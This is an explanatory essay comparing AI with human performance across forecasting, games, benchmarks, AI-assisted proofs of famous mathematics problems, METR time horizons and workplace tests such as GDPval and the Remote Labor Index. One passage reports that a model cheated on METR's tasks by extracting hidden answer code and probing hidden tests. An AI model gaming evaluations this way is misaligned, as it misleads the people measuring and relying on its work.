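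The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, since AI has caught up with the best human teams but has not clearly beaten them. The results would look the same if AI were on its way to surpassing them. If the bots' score stays near zero for several more tournaments while the underlying models improve, that will be good evidence for a ceiling near the human level, while a consistently positive score would be evidence against one. The Preseen forecaster expects further improvement, partly because the bots still have basic faults, such as being unable to read some web pages.

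*AI is not normal technology* argues that later evidence has refuted the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. That claim is too strong for forecasting. The persuasion results are better evidence against the general idea of a ceiling near the human level than against the specific prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have responded to the 2026 results. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say the core of their thesis is its account of how AI affects society, not any particular impact. Much of the thesis would therefore survive a failed prediction. Such a failure would still matter for AI safety, because they say in their original essay that AI will be much easier to control if it can't greatly outperform people using AI, especially at persuasion.

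### How much a superintelligence could still gain

Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates how much better than people a forecaster could be. If strong human forecasters have set a market's probability at 50% and the event is going to happen, the best possible AI would give a probability of 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on which past improvement in forecasting or chess is used to estimate the remaining room for improvement. The blog describes these figures as based on guesses and crude arithmetic. It puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%.

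Even where more intelligence no longer improves results, AI can be cheaper and faster than people. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government that could afford 20 human forecasts a year could buy tens of thousands of AI forecasts for the same money, and use them for decisions that now depend on guesswork.

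Those decisions often require predicting what an action would change, though. A health minister wants to know how many lives a vaccination programme would save compared with having no programme, which is harder to predict than next month's death toll. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought in late 2026 that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these "if this, then what?" questions. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones.

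A ceiling on one task also matters less to an agent that can change the problem, as Gwern's warehouse robot can. For example, a company that can't persuade customers to buy a bad product can make a better one. A superintelligence would have many more such alternatives than a person, so task ceilings are a weak reason to expect its overall achievements to stay near human level.

Tasks that depend on slow real-world tests are a reason to doubt that superintelligence would change everything at once. If doctors need to know whether a drug is safe after ten years of use, the direct test takes ten years. A superintelligence could shorten the wait by finding an early sign of harm in the blood, but it would first need evidence that the sign was reliable.

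## How fast AI has passed humans on single tasks

Two intervals help show whether human level is a ceiling for AI on a particular task. The first is the time AI takes to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best experts. The second is how long it keeps improving after that. If human level were a ceiling, the second interval would be zero.

### Chess, Go, draughts and images

Computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at chess, and about 11 more to reach the best level of 2020, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. The group made similar estimates for three other tasks.

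| Task | From beginner to superhuman | Improvement after that |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | About 11 years, up to 2020 |
| Go | More than 30 years | 3 years, up to 2020 |
| Draughts | About 38 years | 13 years, ending in perfect play |
| Recognising images | 3 years, from an untrained to a trained person | 5 years, up to 2020 |

None of the second intervals is zero. Only the draughts interval ended because there was nothing left to improve. The others end in 2020 because AI Impacts did its research then.

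Human chess ability ranges widely, from about 800 on the Elo rating scale for beginners to a record of 2,882, according to AI Impacts. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, so a beginner would score about one point in 160,000 games against the top player. AI Impacts thinks the human record would probably be lower if players had not been able to learn from chess programs.

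Some of the dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) shows only that programs had reached beginner level by 1987, so the first interval could be much longer than 30 years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers test some programs only against experts, so it is hard to tell when those programs passed beginner level.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) says AI passed the best human players in 1994, when the program Chinook became world champion. But Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had withdrawn from the match because of illness after six games, all draws. The match didn't show that Chinook was better than a healthy Tinsley, so AI may have passed the best humans a little later.

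In the image task, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that programs needed more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, and only three more years to match a trained one. The usual figure for a trained person, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from only one person, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500.

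### AlphaZero's training record

AlphaZero, which learned purely by self-play, went from making random moves to playing chess better than any human in less than four hours. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a chess program that was already far better than any person. It took two hours to overtake the leading program at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

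The four hours are not directly comparable with the 49 years. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games, so four hours of training took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. Over the full nine-hour run it played 44 million games of chess, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. The 49 years also include the time researchers spent inventing methods, whereas the four hours cover only training, after DeepMind had a method that worked.

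AlphaZero's record is still good evidence that the best human play is not the limit in these games. Its rating rose steeply through the whole human range and flattened only well above it.

### Four recent benchmarks

Language models have improved very quickly on several newer benchmarks, but these don't measure the same two intervals as the chess record.

| Benchmark | Human baseline | Best score around launch | Later score |
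|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 60% for the average person tested | Under 5%, March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | No standard figure | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No standard figure | Under 10%, January 2025 | 48.4%, February 2026 |

ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, so a panel of people can solve all of them, although the average person solved about 60%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, which is above the average person's score but below the panel's 100%.

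ARC-AGI-3, which uses unexplained game worlds, has a similar problem, because the fact that people can solve every game doesn't mean any one person solved them all. The score also depends on efficiency. At launch, ARC Prize divided the number of actions in its human baseline by the number the model took, then squared the result. A model that took ten times as many actions as the baseline to finish a level got 1% for it. The 0.50% score in March therefore meant that models failed or were very inefficient, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

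In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day because it was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with the provider adapter, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing a long record of past moves. The 37-point gap measures how much that software helped Astra. The right comparison for progress since March is 0.50% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in six months. Which September score to compare with a person's depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system, as Burnell and colleagues think it should.

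FrontierMath's fourth tier is more relevant to expert ability. It has 50 problems, collected from mathematicians by the research organisation Epoch AI, that could each take a specialist weeks. The answers have to be easy for a computer to check, such as a single large number, so the test excludes proofs, which are most of what mathematicians publish. Epoch has no human score for this tier. In a 2025 contest on 23 problems from the easier tiers, teams of mathematicians averaged 19% in four and a half hours, but specialists with weeks to work would surely have done better.

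The first and last scores on FrontierMath also come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems, and the fourth tier shrank to 43 problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original fourth-tier problems had wrong answers on file, and the best model at launch had solved all of those without getting credit, its true score would have been only about 47%.

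Contamination, where a model has already seen some of the answers, can also inflate scores. A model that can solve 50 questions out of 100 but has seen the answers to 20 of the others will score 70%. OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, though Epoch kept some back to check for contamination. Astra's score would be more convincing if it came from a company without that access.

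Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions from specialists in fields ranging from classics to chemistry. No one person could answer most of them, so a model could beat every individual who took the test and still know less about each subject than the specialist who wrote the question. In 2025 the laboratory FutureHouse found that published research contradicted the exam's answers to about 29% of the text-only biology and chemistry questions. A model would have to repeat those mistakes to score close to 100% on this set of questions, which would suggest that it had seen the answer key.

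The exam's organisers accepted a question only if leading models had failed it, so the first scores were bound to be low. Benchmark designers often choose questions this way because a test that models already pass is of little use. A rise from nearly zero therefore partly reflects this selection. Even a perfect score would show only that a model had caught up with the people who wrote the questions and already knew the answers.

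### Problems that nobody had solved

An AI that solves an open problem in mathematics has done something people haven't yet done, though not necessarily something they couldn't do. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the first such result on a fairly well-known problem to 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points, among *n* points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart.

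On 8 September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the speed can become infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and calls the result by far the most important AI proof up to then, if it holds up.

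*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents needed about 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. The result may depend as much on the number of agents as on the ability of each one.

People were already close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours that others had solved Millennium problems. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had used drafts that he and Alpöge had stored in its programming tool, which OpenAI denied, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Even if OpenAI's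 denial is true, its agents reached the answer only slightly before people who were using AI themselves. The result is therefore good evidence that AI is fast, but much weaker evidence that it can find solutions people can't.

A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by OpenAI's commercial product ChatGPT Pro. Even if every manuscript answered a different problem, more than 80% of the problems would have led to nothing that OpenAI published. No human mathematician has a record like this across so many fields, but the model seems to have failed much more often than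 it succeeded.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to solve the worst cases of a certain logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. If the disproof is correct, some hard problems get harder more slowly than computer scientists had assumed. It would not show that P = NP, or make it faster to find a safe's combination without clues.

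Then on 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes as the most classical and compelling of the prize problems. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get bigger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis implies that the true count differs from this estimate as little as possible. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Computers had checked trillions of these zeros, but there are infinitely many, so checking could never prove the hypothesis.

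Alpöge worked on the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, while Claude supplied key steps. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

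Hardly anyone expected it so soon. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians value such problems because solving one would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

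If Claude found a new basic concept, that would be evidence against Lerchner's abstraction barrier, the idea that models can only recombine concepts people have already discovered. Nobody understands the proof well enough yet to say whether it did. Alessandro Maria Masullo also wrote a rival 900-page draft without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, he reached the same result by himself at about the same time.

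### What a computer check establishes

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. This check is very reliable for the steps, but it doesn't establish that the code proves what its author claims, because a correct proof that 1 + 1 = 2 would pass even if the file were named "Riemann hypothesis".

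The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with this in about a day. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools compared what the code proves with the Mathlib statement and found that the two match exactly. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the steps. Two of these programs come with a proof that they can't accept a false step.

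The Riemann hypothesis would remain unproved only if the experts were wrong about the statement or all the checkers failed together. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

Other claims have had less checking. OpenAI also published Lean code for its Navier–Stokes proof, and three days later the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled". But in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the code doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch probably doesn't affect the result, but the paper may not explain why the checked proof works.

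OpenAI's proof also relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they claim that the fluid's speed can become infinite without such a force. Hindustan Times reported shortly afterwards that they had not yet released a data file needed to check a key step.

OpenAI relied on a committee of five outside physicists for its claim about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles. The prize problem requires showing that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's claim covers only the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the committee said it was satisfied that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem.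 OpenAI had still not released the 1,147-page written proof, which the committee members said they did not claim to fully understand.

The 722 manuscripts vary the most. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs but warned that the others might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument and affected two related papers, and OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These 17 withdrawals and revisions are a small share of the 722, but they reflect only the errors that people found quickly.

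None of these proofs could have won a prize by December 2026, because the Clay institute requires a proof to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules predated AI and that the institute had not decided what to do about the Riemann proof, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

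### Altman's claim about the best scientists

On 2 November, before the Riemann announcement, Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was mostly not as smart as the best scientists at the start of the year, but that it was now mostly smarter than them. Jawa Pos' *Sam Altman Sebut AI Kini Lampaui Ilmuwan Terbaik* (2026) reports the remark, and Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* notes that he gave no concrete evidence.

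The mathematical results are the obvious evidence, and they became stronger after he spoke, but mathematicians have complaints about them. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and the mathematical community. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Maynard, one of the signatories, as saying it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Other mathematicians object that OpenAI publishes far more than anyone can review, so researchers end up checking the company's work without pay.

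The mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further and doubts that the Riemann proof is mathematics at all. She compares it to inventing a helicopter that flies to the top of Everest and calling this mountaineering. The comparison works well if mathematics is meant to help people understand something. But since the helicopter does reach the top, the comparison is less persuasive as an objection to AI's ability.

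People may be unable to follow a proof simply because it is badly written, so their difficulty doesn't show that its author is smarter than they are. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his research, thinks the Navier–Stokes paper could help the field after serious rewriting, which suggests that people can understand its ideas. Leading mathematicians are also expected to choose good questions and explain the answers, and the evidence that AI surpasses people at those tasks is much weaker.

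Altman's claim was about scientists in general, but mathematics is unusually favourable to AI. A computer can check a proof written in Lean within hours, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that works. A biologist who proposes a new cause of a disease has no such checker. Success at proofs may carry over to programming, and perhaps to theoretical physics, but it doesn't establish that AI is better than the best biologists at biology. There is good evidence that AI now beats nearly all mathematicians at finding certain kinds of proof, but not that it is "mostly smarter than the best scientists".

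The second part of the Yang–Mills problem would be a harder test. OpenAI's model built on techniques that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the first part by the 1990s. He knows of no similar work to build on for the second part, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

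## How AI compares with people on real work

Most paid work is harder to check than a mathematical proof. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so success in mathematics is only part of the evidence needed to meet that definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. They recommend tracking how AI does on real tasks over time.

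Researchers have compared AI with people on real work in several ways, and models from the same year can look nearly equal to professionals on one measure and almost useless on another.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

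METR works out the figure in four steps:

1. It pays people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, for example, the result is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools.
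3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and another at which it crosses 80%.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, so doubling a task's length has the same effect on the curve whether it starts at one minute or one hour. One way to write it is

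p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 on the original tasks as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that *b* is about 0.8, and the rest of the curve follows.

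| Time a person needs | GPT-5's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Extrapolating the same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

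### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first four figures below come from that set. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, so the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures here are probably a little high.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
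|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or about every 4.7 months. The original paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024.

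Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, GPT-4's 80% horizon was under a minute and Mythos Preview's was about four hours. An employer who could accept failure half the time could give Mythos a task that takes a person two working days, but one who needed an 80% success rate would have to limit it to tasks that take a person half a day, even if the work closely resembled METR's tasks.

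METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Few of them are that long, and as of January, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, a handful of results determines where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose the estimate depended on ten tasks of 16 hours each, and the curve was as steep as GPT-5's. A model that completed five of them would have a horizon of 16 hours, and completing one more would raise it to about 27 hours.

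The estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. He couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could also affect the doubling time.

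### Measurements since the summer of 2026

Cheating has also made horizons harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR found that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and handled the cheating. The cheating may show that the model is skilled at hacking, but not that it can do the task an employer wanted.

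METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September to judge how much the model might speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). It relied on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and presented new evidence on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.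 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Judgment is hard for a computer to score during training, so it makes sense that AI's judgment has lagged behind its coding. A computer could score METR's original tasks, but METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A program may pass every test and still be too badly organised for anyone else to maintain.

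The people METR timed were also new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. METR thinks they probably took longer than professionals would in their ordinary jobs, so a two-hour horizon probably means less than two hours of work for an experienced employee.

### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how well their own agents do tasks that employees need done. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own.

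| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose quickly. But a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of only two or three hours, while METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model it evaluated in the spring.

Naam thinks this gap shows that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous tasks and for faults in the tools. Extrapolating from METR's results would predict about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his estimates.

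Some of the gap comes from whose working time the estimates use. Naam acknowledges that a specialist might do one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers behind its figures. If OpenAI's estimates refer to specialists who know the project, this could account for a factor of ten, leaving a gap of a little over threefold. The horizon would still take about eight months to grow that much if it doubles every 4.7 months. Naam expects the gap to widen, though, because he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

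Researchers also change which tasks they give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may explain part of the improvement. If researchers had learned to avoid tasks the agents were bad at, the success rate would have risen even with the same model. If they had instead started assigning harder tasks, the figures would understate the progress. OpenAI's data is better than METR's for judging work at OpenAI but worse for comparing models, because the tasks change.

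### Professional documents and freelance projects

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to compare AI with professionals in 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy, including nursing, law and accounting. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a spreadsheet. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a person's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good.

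Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best at the launch, producing work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These percentages include ties, so an AI that matched the professionals would score above 50%. For example, if experts called 20% of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, it would score 60%. By that standard, Opus 4.1 was somewhat below professional level and GPT-5.4 was well above it.

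The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours and cost more than $600. The AI gets the client's instructions and files. Evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

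The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In early 2026, before the release of Astra or Opus 5.5, the top score was still below 5%. Failures included eight seconds of video for a client who had asked for eight minutes, a house that changed from one view to the next, and files that wouldn't open.

Both sets of results could be accurate, because the tests cover different work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which suits a model trained on text. The Remote Labor Index includes more video, audio and 3D design, and its projects take about four times as long.

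Longer projects also give a system more chances to fail. Suppose a project has ten parts, and a system does each part as well as a professional 70% of the time. If the parts were independent, the system would match the professional on all ten in 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of projects. Graders who judged the parts separately would find that the system usually matched the professional, while a client who judged the whole project would almost always find that it fell short. Real parts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the two results don't contradict each other.

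GDPval also gives the AI complete instructions and judges one finished product, so the AI never has to find out what the client wants or respond to criticism. OpenAI found that GPT-5 did worse when the instructions left out some context. A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. OpenAI's graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a patient the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. An employer might prefer a professional who was slightly worse on average but never failed this badly.

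### Long tasks and partial credit

The research firm SemiAnalysis built a newer test, GDPx, partly in response to these limitations. The test covers 11 valuable fields, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). The AI has up to eight hours for each task and may have to find what it needs among thousands of files, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. SemiAnalysis wants GDPx to replace GDPval, which it sees as a test of producing documents in one go.

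Claude Opus 5.5 came first in November with 12%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $51.41 on average. If 12% means about one success in eight attempts, each success cost about $430, which may still be cheap compared with a day of a specialist's time.

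The 12% score probably understates what Opus 5.5 can do. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters held back both Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra comes first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment are left out. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, and they have good reason to look for tasks that models can't yet do. The low score suggests that an agent's work on such tasks still needs checking, but it doesn't show by itself that people are better, because a person might also fail many of them in eight hours.

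Scores on OSWorld 2.0, the test of everyday computer use, appear to show the opposite, though scores on long computer tasks depend heavily on whether a model gets partial credit for unfinished tasks. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* lists 81.8% for Opus 5.5, a figure from Anthropic, and 73.5% for Astra.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks of ten steps each. A model that completes only the first eight steps of every task would score 80% with partial credit and 0% if only finished tasks counted. A model that finishes 80 tasks and makes no progress on the others would score 80% either way. Full completion is usually the better guide to whether AI could replace an employee, because an expenses claim that is filled in but not submitted is of little use to the accounts department. Partial credit is better for measuring progress and estimating how much work would be left for a person. Journal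 du Net lists only one percentage per model, so readers can't tell how many tasks either model finished.

### An uneven capability profile

A system has an uneven capability profile if it is far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. Todd gave several examples in early 2026. Models could read and recall text better than any person, but often failed at simple web navigation and couldn't pilot a drone. They also did badly at running a vending machine when someone tried to scam them, and at judging how confident to be in their own statements. Some of these weaknesses, especially in using computers, have probably shrunk since then.

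Time horizons are similarly uneven. METR compared several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), using less detailed data than for its main measure. The horizon was at least an hour on many coding and reasoning benchmarks but only about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen. It was rising exponentially in most fields, though at different rates. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the longest were 100 hours, the shortest might be a few minutes.

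Success rates can vary widely even within one occupation. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

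A single comparison with "human level" is hard to interpret when an agent is better than people at some tasks in a job and worse at others. Suppose a job consists of ten kinds of task and an agent does nine of them better than a person. The employer may still need someone for the tenth. But if ten people hold that job, one of them could do the tenth task for everyone while agents did the rest. The agents would then have taken over most of the work without being able to do the whole job. OpenAI's definition refers to most economically valuable *work*, so it matters whether a system must replace whole jobs or only tasks within them.

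### How small errors add up

Long tasks are difficult partly because one mistake can spoil everything that follows. If a task has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and nobody can correct an error, the chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
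| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

The same arithmetic explains how a small improvement can have a large effect. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising that rate to 99.9% gives it an even chance of completing 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the system could manage tasks ten times as long.

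Real results don't follow this model exactly. If every step had the same chance of error, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon, since 0.99²² is about 80% and 0.99⁶⁹ is about 50%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was more than five times its 80% horizon. This wider gap suggests that some short tasks are very hard for GPT-5 and some long ones are easy, as does METR's finding about tasks with consistent successes and failures.

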